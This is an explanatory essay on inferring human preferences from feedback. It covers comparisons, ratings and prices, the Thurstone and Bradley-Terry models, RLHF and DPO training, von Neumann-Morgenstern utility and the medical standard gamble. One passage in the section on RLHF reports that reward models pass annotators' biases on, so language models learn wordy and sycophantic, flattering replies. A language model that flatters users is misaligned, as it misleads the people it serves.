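# Inferring what people want from their feedback: learning from comparisons and estimating expected utility

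## What is asked of people, and what is inferred

Preference learning and expected utility estimation are two families of methods for inferring what people want from their answers. Preference learning starts with comparisons, which record which of two options a person chose, and fits a score to each option so that the scores predict the choices. Expected utility estimation aims to measure how good each option is on average, usually from ratings, prices or choices between gambles. Both have roots in early twentieth-century economics and psychology, and both now matter to AI developers, who cannot write down a formula for what makes a reply good and so have to learn one from feedback.

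The best-known technique for inferring what people want from their feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces it to problems whose goals are hard to specify. Lambert suggests that RLHF works so well partly because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

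### Four kinds of answer

The simplest thing to ask an annotator, a person who supplies feedback for training, is which of two replies to the same prompt is better. The answer doesn't show whether either reply was good, because an annotator who sees two wrong replies still picks the less wrong one. Some interfaces also ask how much better the winner is. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, but Lambert reports that the researchers reduced each answer to a win or loss before training on it. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proposes a training method that keeps the extra detail by requiring the gap between the two replies' scores to match both the direction and the degree of the preference.

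A rating scores a single option, for example with one to five stars or a thumbs up or down. Ratings would be more informative than choices if everyone used the scores in the same way and the steps between them were equal, but neither condition obviously holds. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) cites psychometric literature according to which people struggle to assign numerical scores but can reliably put things in order. *Preferences and How to Learn Them*, a set of notes on how economists model choice, offers the possible explanation that people only have an ordering in their heads, and so have no numbers to report. Developers mostly train on comparisons, and sometimes turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the top-rated reply with a lower-rated one.

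A third option is to ask for a price. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, had five annotators compare more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot replies and state how much they would pay to get the better reply instead of the worse one. In one pair, the better reply answered a question about common data structures by listing them, and the worse was a spreadsheet error message. The annotator valued the difference at 6.34 on the study's scale. For two accurate replies about the phrase "nuclear family", one more formal and informative than the other, the figure was 0.13. The annotators reported that naming a price took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than only choosing the better reply. However, they never actually paid, and treating their stated prices as utilities also assumes that every extra dollar is worth the same to a person.

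Finally, one can ask people to choose between a sure thing and a gamble, such as a mediocre reply every time or a reply that is excellent nine times in ten and bad the tenth. Decision theorists have long treated such questions as the proper way to measure how much people want things. Language model developers have mostly not asked them, and *Preferences and How to Learn Them* reports no known training experiment that measured people's preferences over gambles on a model's outputs.

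### Utility functions, ordinal and cardinal

All four kinds of answer are evidence about a utility function, a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person wants more. The numbers only have to fit the person's preferences and need not measure pleasure or any other feeling. Some preferences fit no such rule.

The main requirement is transitivity. If a person finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then she must find C at least as good as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the standard result that, for a finite set of options, a utility function can represent a person's preferences exactly when they are transitive and complete. Preferences are complete when the person can compare any two options. Someone who strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function, because A's utility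 would have to be greater than itself.

Preferences can form a cycle when a different feature decides each comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. A buyer prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball. In each comparison, she finds the two boxes equally attractive in the other two colours. The usual objection to cyclic preferences is that they cost money. A stamp collector who has them and will pay ten cents for each swap she likes can end up with her original stamp after three swaps, thirty cents poorer.

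Suppose a person's preferences meet the conditions for a utility function to exist. How much the function's numbers mean depends on which changes to them would leave the information intact.

An ordinal utility function records only how options rank, so any increasing transformation of it represents the same preferences. If three options have utilities 1, 2 and 3, the numbers 1, 2 and 1,000 would work just as well. A cardinal utility function also records how the gaps between options compare. The only changes that preserve this information are multiplying every number by the same positive constant and adding the same constant to every number, which gives u′ = a·u + b, with a > 0. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a change of this kind. It changes the zero and the size of a degree, but the step from 27 to 29 degrees Celsius is still as large as the step from 41 to 43.

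The difference matters when a choice involves risk. Suppose two people both prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. The utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 0, 0.9 and 1 for the first person, and 0, 0.1 and 1 for the second. Each can choose either Bangkok for certain or a fair coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff. The toss has an expected utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 for both people. The first therefore chooses Bangkok, which has a utility of 0.9 for them, while the second chooses the toss because Bangkok's utility for them is only 0.1.

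Yet the two people rank the cities identically, so if they answer without error, no number of questions of the form "Bangkok or Cardiff?" can distinguish them. Although their utilities are the same ordinal function, they are different cardinal functions, because no shift and rescaling that keeps Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 can move Bangkok from 0.9 to 0.1.

The same setup can measure the missing quantity if the coin is replaced with a lottery whose chance of Cardiff is adjusted until the person no longer cares whether she gets the lottery or Bangkok. If she reaches that point at a three in four chance, Bangkok's utility is 0.75, three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The two travellers above would reach it at 90 percent and 10 percent. All of this assumes that people value a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. A theorem of John von Neumann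 and Oskar Morgenstern gives conditions on preferences under which people can be described as doing so.

The lottery does not provide a common unit for different people. Both travellers have Cardiff at 1, but only because the scale sets each person's best option at 1. Cardiff might be the trip of a lifetime for one of them and the best of several poor options for the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nothing in either person's preferences settles this, so adding up utilities across people always requires an extra assumption.

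### Two things called expected utility

The average in the holiday example is expected utility in decision theorists' usual sense. One person faces several possible outcomes, and the average weights the utility of each by its probability.

Machine learning researchers also use "expected utility" for a different kind of average. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) starts from the observation that people's answers depend on things missing from the learner's data, which it calls hidden context. Hidden context may be the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator had in mind, a fact the annotator knew and the learner did not, or a momentary slip of judgment. If u(a, z) is the utility of option a when the hidden context is z, then the expected utility of a is the average of u(a, z) over all the values z might take, which doesn't require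 anyone to be uncertain about anything.

Their main example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its makers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else. To use invented numbers, suppose 80 percent of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information, while the other 20 percent gain 10. The average is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so the information has positive expected utility in the hidden-context sense, even though users prefer something else in four out of five comparisons.

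Siththaranjan and colleagues judge preference learning by this second standard. They show that a score fitted to comparisons need not put the options in the same order as their average utility over hidden context, because the fitted score follows each option's average rate of winning against the others (its Borda count). But fitting a function to numerical reports of utility by least squares does converge to the average utility.

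That is an advantage of numerical feedback, but it depends on the extra assumption about people that lotteries could not supply. The −1 and the 10 above belong to different students, and averaging them makes sense only if the students share a unit. Whitfill and Slocum face a version of this problem with their prices, and handle it by dividing each annotator's answers by that annotator's standard deviation. They also treat the preferences to be learned as those of a single party, the developer, so the question of fairness between people does not arise. Both conventions are reasonable, but neither measures how much one person's dollar matters compared with another's.

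### From answers to behaviour

In RLHF, the inferred score becomes the target of further training. Lambert describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect preference data and use it to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a score. They usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, which relates the odds of choosing one reply over another to the difference between their scores. Finally, they have the language model write many replies, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Modern developers combine this with other training, including reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, but they still rely heavily on RLHF and its relatives where quality is a matter of judgment.

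During that last step, the reward model scores each reply in place of a human annotator. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses, it approximates annotators' preferences, not a true reward, which nobody observes. Errors in its scores therefore affect how the language model behaves. If annotators tend to favour replies that are long or flatter them, the reward model will score such replies highly and the language model will learn to produce more of them. Lambert lists wordiness and sycophancy among the biases that pass from preference data to finished models in this way.

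A subtler problem is how training uses the score. A language model draws its replies at random, so choosing between two models is in effect choosing between two gambles. Whitfill and Slocum write the training objective as finding the model with the highest average learned reward, weighting each reply by its probability under the model. This is expected utility in the first sense, with reward as the utility. Such an average requires cardinal numbers, but the underlying data usually consist only of wins and losses.

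Their illustration compares two models on three prompts. The first model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. The second has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although it is plainly worse overall because its advantages total only 0.4.

### Where the views part

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm working only from comparisons can be relied on to find the most preferred model, and they conclude that comparisons are the wrong data. But real people make errors when they compare replies, and those errors may be informative about how strong their preferences are. If 95 percent of annotators choose A over B and only 55 percent choose C over D, the first gap is bigger under the Bradley-Terry model. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that common training methods often pick up strength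 of preference implicitly, partly because neural networks tend to give similar scores to similar replies. The objection is that people may agree almost unanimously about a trivial difference, such as an obvious spelling mistake. It is still disputed whether comparisons show strength of preference at all, and under what assumptions.

Noise also affects methods that average ratings, but differently. Random slips may average out, whereas an annotator who never gives more than a four shifts every average she contributes to. Comparisons remove the effect of her personal scale, but they also lose any direct record of how strongly she felt.

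Annotators' time is also expensive. A price or a rating might carry more information than a choice but be less reliable, so it is unclear how many answers of each kind a learner needs. The number depends on the goal. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* examines how few ordinal answers suffice to recover the ranking of a set of items, which is a more modest aim than recovering the distances between them.

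A reward model mostly scores replies that no annotator has read. A score that predicts the collected answers very well may still be wrong on new prompts, or on the unusual replies that a language model produces when optimized for high scores. It is not obvious in advance whether a score fitted to choices or one fitted to ratings and prices will be more accurate in these cases.

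## The case for learning from comparisons

People find comparisons easier to give than scores, which is the simplest argument for using them. In Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines rating a single action by an AI system. He finds this very hard, and choosing between two actions much easier. A fair rating depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done, and a rater often has no absolute sense of how good one option is.

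Finer scores are also harder to use consistently. To reward small improvements, a rater has to give slightly different scores to slightly different replies, perhaps 0.62 to one and 0.63 to another. She then has to apply the same scale to thousands of replies, because a small drift in what she means by 0.62 would outweigh the difference. Someone who compares two replies side by side doesn't have to remember a scale. Several annotators don't need to share one either, since a harsh rater and a generous one can still choose the same reply.

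*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to Atari games and simulated robots. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. A typical answer took three to five seconds. With about 900 answers, which took less than an hour to give, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour that is hard to specify in a handwritten reward function.

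The team asked for comparisons rather than scores mainly because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. This was an impression from running the project, and only later experiments measured how noisy the two kinds of answer are. The team did run a related test in which a program that knew each clip's true reward replaced the human. They trained one reward predictor on the program's comparisons and another on its exact scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. This advantage can't have come from human error, since the program made none. It probably arose because the rewards varied so much in size that a network had trouble fitting them. In the Atari games, where the team had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

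### How choices become numbers

Comparisons can show how far apart options are in value, as well as their order, because people are inconsistent and tend to waver more between options that are close in value. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone turned this observation into a method of measurement in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He wanted to scale things like handwriting samples and children's drawings, whose excellence no instrument can measure. *Three Psychophysical Laws* points out that no objective criterion settles whether any one of these judgments is correct. The only data are the proportions of judgments that go each way.

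In Thurstone's model, each option makes an impression equal to a fixed utility plus a random error, and the person picks whichever option makes the stronger impression at that moment. She picks A over B when

u(A) + ε(A) > u(B) + ε(B).

Thurstone treated the errors as normally distributed. (Strictly, he defined the scale as the spacing of options that makes the errors normal.) If the errors are independent and all have the same standard deviation s, the chance that she picks A is Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (s√2)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If we know how often she picks A, we can invert this formula to find the gap between the two utilities.

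The Bradley-Terry model follows from the same assumptions, except that the error has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, give a psychological reason for choosing this distribution. Suppose an impression combines a great many small stimuli. Its error will be close to normal if the impression is their average, but often close to Gumbel if it is the strongest of them.

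The formula takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose A's impression comes out at x. The person picks A if B's impression falls below x, which has probability exp(−e^(u(B)−x)). The probability density of A's impression at x is e^(u(A)−x) · exp(−e^(u(A)−x)). Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible x gives

P(A over B) = ∫ e^(u(A)−x) · exp(−(e^u(A) + e^u(B)) · e^(−x)) dx.

Substituting t = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of e^u(A) · exp(−(e^u(A) + e^u(B)) · t) from t = 0 to infinity, and therefore

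P(A over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

The last expression is the logistic function of the gap, usually written σ(u(A) − u(B)). Equivalently, the log odds of choosing A equal the gap. Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1928 as a way to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

Suppose that A beats B 73 percent of the time, and B beats C 73 percent of the time. The odds in each case are 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. A therefore scores about 1 above B and B about 1 above C, which puts A about 2 above C. Even if nobody has compared A with C, the model predicts that A beats C with odds of 2.7 × 2.7, or about 7.3 to 1, which is 88 percent of the time.

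Thurstone's normal errors would give 89 percent, so the choice of model makes almost no difference here. It matters more for lopsided pairs. When two items are five steps of this size apart, the Bradley-Terry model predicts an upset about once in 150 comparisons, and Thurstone's model predicts one about once in 900.

One can also derive the formula without mentioning errors. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed what is now called Luce's choice axiom, which requires the relative chance of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever else is on the menu. If a diner is twice as likely to order soup as salad from a long menu, she must be twice as likely to order soup when those are the only two dishes. Every option then has a positive weight, and the chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight on the menu. With two options and weights written as e^u,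 this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that choices between two options can't establish that the errors are Gumbel, because some other, rather odd distributions predict exactly the same choices. Once people also choose among three options, only Gumbel errors fit Luce's axiom. Yellott also found that a weaker principle than Luce's axiom is enough to single out Gumbel errors. Suppose one tray holds a coffee, a tea and a milk, and another holds ten identical cups of each. It seems reasonable that a person should be equally likely to choose coffee from either tray. Among models of Thurstone's kind, only the one with Gumbel errors guarantees this.

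### What the numbers mean

Adding 10 to every score leaves the differences between scores the same, so the predictions don't change. Only these differences are identified, meaning that unlimited comparisons would determine them, and the choice of zero point is a convention.

The unit of the scores is the amount of randomness in the choices, so a gap is large or small only relative to that randomness. If the same person became more distracted and her errors doubled in size, her preferences would stay the same, but a score gap would shrink from 1 to 0.5, and her chance of choosing the higher-scored option would drop from 73 to 62 percent.

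With that unit, comparisons can reveal how far apart options are in value, which seemed to require lotteries. The two travellers both rank Cardiff over Bangkok over Amsterdam, but the first places Bangkok nine tenths of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, and the second places it one tenth of the way up. If Amsterdam and Cardiff are 5 units apart for both, the first traveller will choose Cardiff over Bangkok only 62 percent of the time, but Bangkok over Amsterdam 99 percent of the time. For the second traveller the two percentages are reversed. We can therefore tell the travellers apart by repeating these questions enough times, without asking either of them about a gamble.

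In this case, the model recovers expected utility in the hidden-context sense. If a momentary impression is a fixed utility plus an error whose average is the same for every option, then averaging over the errors leaves the fixed utility, up to a constant. So when the model's assumptions hold, preference learning estimates the same quantity that averaging ratings is meant to estimate. There is dispute over whether real errors behave this way, and so whether the fitted gaps measure how much people care.

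### Training on comparisons

For a fixed list of options, fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number of wins.

A reward model has to score replies that nobody has compared, so developers replace the list of scores with a network r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a reply y. They often start from the language model itself and add a final layer that outputs a single number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard training loss. For a winning reply y_w and a losing reply y_l, it is

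loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

averaged over all the comparisons. If the network scores the two replies equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the winner is ahead by 1, and rises to 1.31 if the loser is ahead by 1. Training nudges the network towards scores that would have made the annotators' choices less surprising.

Christiano and colleagues had used the same loss, except that they assumed people answer at random 10 percent of the time, however obvious the choice, so the predicted chance of a win never exceeds 95 percent. Without this correction, a single careless click on an easy pair can change the scores a lot.

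Since the two replies answer the same prompt, the loss would not change if the network added a constant to all its scores for that prompt, and the constant could differ from prompt to prompt. A reply that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a reply that scores 2 on another. Rafailov and colleagues show that this is harmless for the usual kind of training. The constant is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it can't affect which reply is best.

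They then use this freedom to do without a separate reward model. In ordinary RLHF, developers train the language model π to maximize its average reward (expected utility in the decision theorist's sense), minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as, π_ref. A number β sets the size of the penalty. For any reward function, the best possible model is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

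In words, it multiplies the original probability of each reply by a factor that grows with the reply's reward, and then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Calculating Z(x) would mean summing over every possible reply, which is far too expensive. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put what remains into the reward-model loss and train the language model on it directly:

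loss = −log σ(β · log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))).

This method is called direct preference optimization, or DPO. Suppose β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the winning reply and halved that of the losing one. The implied reward gap is 0.5 × (log 2 + log 2), or 0.69, which corresponds to a two-in-three chance that an annotator picks the winner. Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with the largest updates coming from pairs where the loser has the higher implied reward.

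In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It did as well or better on summaries and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

DPO drops the reward model but still uses the Bradley-Terry model to convert comparisons into scores, and it tends to overfit when one reply always wins (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*). The formula never assigns a probability of exactly 100 percent, so training can always lower the loss a little by pushing the two replies' scores further apart. A variant, Identity Preference Optimization, aims for a fixed gap instead.

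### What the model assumes

Thurstone was unusually explicit about what has to be true for any of this to work. In the general form of his law,

u(A) − u(B) = z · √(s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B),

where z is the point on the normal curve that matches A's share of wins (0.61 for 73 percent), s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two errors, and r is the correlation between them. If every pair could have its own correlation, there would always be more unknowns than observed proportions, and no amount of data would pin down the scale. The simplest version sets r to zero and makes all the spreads equal. Thurstone recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling". The Bradley-Terry model, as derived from Gumbel errors, relies on the same two simplifications.

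*Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example of how unequal spreads can hide a difference in distance. Judgments of specimen B vary 1.5 times as much as those of A, and judgments of C vary 1.5 times as much as those of B. B beats A 71 percent of the time, and C beats B equally often. The distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B, but the equal-spread model would place the three at equal intervals because it doesn't account for people being less sure about the more variable specimens.

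A judge's errors on two specimens can also be correlated. Thurstone noted that a judge in a generous mood will think better of both specimens, which makes the correlation positive. The correlation is negative when a very fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. He thought this contrast effect was slight for complicated things like handwriting, and considered it safe to set the correlation to zero for them.

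Another assumption is that everyone's answers come from one underlying utility function. Thurstone allowed pooling the answers of many judges only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". A single set of scores also rules out cycles (A over B, B over C, and C over A), whether in one person's usual choices or in a majority's.

Finally, the comparisons have to connect the options. If annotators compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, the data don't determine how the poems' scores relate to the recipes'. Finite scores require a slightly stronger condition, that however the options are split into two groups, some option in each group has beaten one in the other. An option that never loses, for example, has no finite best-fitting score. Preference data for language models usually fall far short of this condition,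 since annotators don't compare replies to different prompts and may see only two replies to each prompt. The separate comparisons are linked by the network's tendency to give similar replies similar scores.

### Near duplicates

The best-known counterexample to the model concerns buses. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* teaches transport modelling with a version in which a commuter can travel by car or by bus, and both take equally long. The model gives each a probability of one half. Suppose half of the buses are red and half are blue, and the modeller lists them as separate options. All three options have the same utility, so the model gives each a probability of one third. The car's share falls from a half to a third only because the modeller lists the buses by colour. A sensible forecast would leave the car at one half and give each colour of bus a quarter.

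Luce's axiom causes the problem because it fixes the odds of choosing the car over the red bus at one to one, whether or not there is a blue bus. A commuter who feels like taking a bus today feels that way about both colours, so the errors for the two buses are almost the same rather than independent.

The problem can remain even if annotators only ever choose between two options. When the two buses are equally fast, the Bradley-Terry model can fit all three pairs, because the right answer for each is one half. But suppose the red bus is a minute faster. Nearly everyone, say 99 percent, now takes it over the blue bus, while commuters still split evenly between the car and either bus. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this, because if the blue bus and the car are level, and the red bus beats the blue bus 99 percent of the time, it must beat the car 99 percent of the time too. Fitted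 to equal numbers of all three comparisons, the model predicts that the red bus beats the blue bus 81 percent of the time instead of 99, and the car 68 percent of the time instead of 50.

Two replies from the same language model can be near duplicates in this way. If they differ only in one clumsy phrase, annotators' feelings about everything else cancel out, and the better-worded reply wins almost every time. The fitted gap between them will be large, even though both might win about equally often against a completely different answer.

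### Loosening the assumptions

A model is misspecified when its assumptions about how people answer are false, and the Bradley-Terry model is always misspecified to some degree. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to relax its assumptions. This is difficult partly because the same assumptions make the model useful. With 100 options there are 4,950 pairs, each with its own win rate, but the model has to estimate only 99 gaps between the options' scores. Dropping any of the assumptions means having to estimate more from the same answers.

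One assumption that can be relaxed is the shape of the link function, the curve that converts a gap between scores into a probability of winning. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) learns this curve from the data. The method first fits scores with the usual logistic curve. It then holds the scores fixed and finds the curve that best matches the observed win rates, requiring only that a bigger gap never mean a lower chance of winning and that the two sides' chances add up to 1. It does this by sorting the pairs by gap and averaging neighbours whose win rates are in the wrong order. It can then refit the scores to the new curve and keep alternating between the two steps.

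Yamasaki tested the method on simulated players whose true curve produced many more upsets at large gaps than the logistic curve allows. It usually ranked the players slightly better. With plenty of data, the rank correlation with the held-out results rose from about 0.79 to 0.80. The method also improved most rankings of English football teams, American baseball teams and professional tennis players from their match results.

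When data were scarce, the ordinary model overfitted badly and the new one less so, which explains some of these gains regardless of the curve's shape. Repeating the cycle too often made the new model overfit as well, and fitting the curve just once usually predicted results best. The learned curve can also have flat stretches, which produce ties between options with different scores, so Yamasaki recommends ranking by Borda count instead. A flexible curve also leaves the scores without a fixed unit, because doubling every score and stretching the curve to match doesn't change any prediction.

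A better curve doesn't solve the problem of the buses either. As long as the curve keeps rising, a blue bus that ties with the car must have the same score as the car, so the red bus must beat both equally often. Transport modellers handle this by grouping similar options and letting the options in each group share part of their error. Another remedy is a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores. If half of commuters strongly prefer cars, half strongly prefer buses, and everyone likes to save a minute, the mixture reproduces the red bus's win rates of 99 percent against the blue bus and 50 percent against the car. But Fang and colleagues call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze", and Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that choices between two replies can't be used to identify the hidden types of annotator. Identifying them requires annotators to rank at least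 three replies at a time.

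## The case for measuring utility directly

Preference learning infers how much better one option is than another from the mistakes people make when comparing them, so someone who never makes a mistake reveals only her ranking. The case for expected utility estimation is that some decisions depend on the size of the differences between options, and anyone making such a decision should ask about it directly.

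Many medical decisions are like this. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, study the choice of whether to have a prenatal test for Down's syndrome. Two tests can detect it, but both can cause a miscarriage. Suppose that 1 pregnancy in 100 is affected and that the test causes a miscarriage 1 time in 200 (these numbers are invented). The test is worth having if finding out about an affected pregnancy matters more than half as much as avoiding a miscarriage. So two women can agree that a miscarriage would be worse than not finding out, and still both be right to make different choices. Clinicians have often avoided the problem by using one utility function for all patients, which led them to recommend testing for all women over 35. In the decision model that Chajewska and colleagues analysed, the best choice depended heavily on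 the patient's own utilities.

Developers choosing between two versions of a chatbot face the same kind of trade-off, as in Whitfill and Slocum's example of the corrected medical error.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Gambles can measure a person's utilities only if those utilities exist. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that they exist for anyone whose preferences over gambles are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions. Let L, M and N be gambles, counting a sure outcome as a gamble with one prize.

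1. Continuity: if the person prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between M and a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
2. Independence: she finds L at least as good as M exactly when she finds "L with probability p, otherwise N" at least as good as "M with probability p, otherwise N", for any N and any p above zero.

Continuity rules out absolute priorities. Someone violates it if she would refuse even a tiny chance of death to get rid of a headache. Independence requires that someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water. The chance of water is the same in both tosses, so it gives her no reason to change her preference.

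Suppose L gives outcome x_i with probability p_i, and M gives it with probability q_i. The theorem states that if the four conditions hold, there is a utility function u such that she finds L at least as good as M exactly when

Σ p_i · u(x_i) ≥ Σ q_i · u(x_i).

Any other function that does this has the form a·u + b, with a > 0, so her preferences over gambles determine a cardinal utility function.

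The proof is easy to follow when the number of outcomes is finite. By continuity, every outcome x is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and we can define u(x) as the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, we can replace each prize in a complicated lottery with its matching gamble without making the lottery better or worse. For example, a lottery that gives x half the time and y half the time, with u(x) = 0.8 and u(y) = 0.3, becomes a 55 percent chance of the best outcome and a 45 percent chance of the worst. Every lottery then becomes a gamble between the same two outcomes, and the person prefers whichever has the higher chance of the better one. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, in the decision theorist's sense of an average over uncertain outcomes.

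The theorem justifies averaging these particular numbers, even if nobody does the calculation in their head. The numbers already include the person's attitude to monetary risk. Someone whose only savings are $1,000 can rationally refuse to stake them on a 20 percent chance of $10,000, because her utility for money rises steeply at first and then flattens out.

### The standard gamble

The proof also gives a way to measure utility, which health economists call the standard gamble. It works like the lottery that placed Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff. The analyst assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The person then compares getting an intermediate outcome for certain with a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The analyst adjusts p until the person is indifferent between the two, and that value of p is the intermediate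 outcome's utility.

Oliver (2003), in *The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble*, asked people to imagine choosing between 10 more years of life and a treatment that could either give them 40 years or kill them immediately. If a person insists on at least a 60 percent chance of success, 10 years has a utility of 0.6 for her, on a scale where 40 years is 1 and immediate death is 0. In pilot interviews, some people struggled with the idea of being indifferent between the two options, so Oliver asked for the lowest chance of success they would accept.

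Interviewers more often search for the point of indifference by offering a series of probabilities. They may lower p a little at a time, alternate between high and low values, or keep halving the interval that must contain the answer. Chajewska and colleagues cite research showing that the final number depends on which procedure the interviewer uses. People make most of their errors when p is close to their point of indifference, which is where the method needs precision.

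Health economists usually assign full health a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. Multiplying a health state's utility by the number of years spent in it gives quality-adjusted life years. A treatment that raises a patient from 0.6 to 0.9 for ten years adds three quality-adjusted life years, and a health service can compare it with a treatment that saves a few lives. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) calls this model the most widely used in medical decision analysis. In addition to the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, the model assumes that each extra year in a given state is worth as much as the last. Supporters of the standard gamble have called it the gold standard for valuing health, because medical decisions nearly always involve risk and the method follows from a theory of choice under risk.

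If a gamble includes death as a possible outcome, a patient's answer can also depend on considerations that have little to do with the health state. *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* gives the example of a patient with a moral rule against suicide, who may refuse any gamble with a 50 percent chance of immediate death. She would appear extremely averse to risk, and her health state would get a higher utility than another method might give it.

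### Distorted probabilities

The main objection to the standard gamble is that people don't treat a 70 percent chance as 70 percent. In experiments they tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose between gambles, represents this with a weighting function. Their 1992 version is

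w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ is 1, w(p) equals p. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of γ for gains was 0.61, which gives a 5 percent chance a weight of 0.13 and a 95 percent chance a weight of 0.79. The curve crosses the line w(p) = p at a probability of about one third.

Suppose a person says she is indifferent between living with a health problem and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of full health. On a scale where full health has a utility of 1, the standard gamble gives the health problem a utility of 0.70. But if she weights the chance of full health as w(0.70), which is about 0.53, the health problem's utility is only about 0.53. An analyst who used 0.70 would estimate her gain from a cure as 0.30, when it is actually about 0.47.

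One answer can't show whether someone is distorting the probabilities. Suppose she is indifferent between $10 for certain and a 60 percent chance of $20. Her utility for money may flatten out, so that $10 is worth 0.6 times as much to her as $20. Or she may value every dollar equally and treat the 60 percent chance as if it were 50 percent.

### Two ways of asking the same question

A question about a gamble contains four quantities: the sure outcome, the better prize, the worse prize and the probability of winning the better prize. The analyst can fix any three and ask for the fourth. In the standard gamble, a probability-equivalent method, the analyst asks for the probability. In a certainty-equivalent method, the analyst fixes the gamble and asks which sure outcome would be just as good. If people maximize expected utility, both methods give the same utility function.

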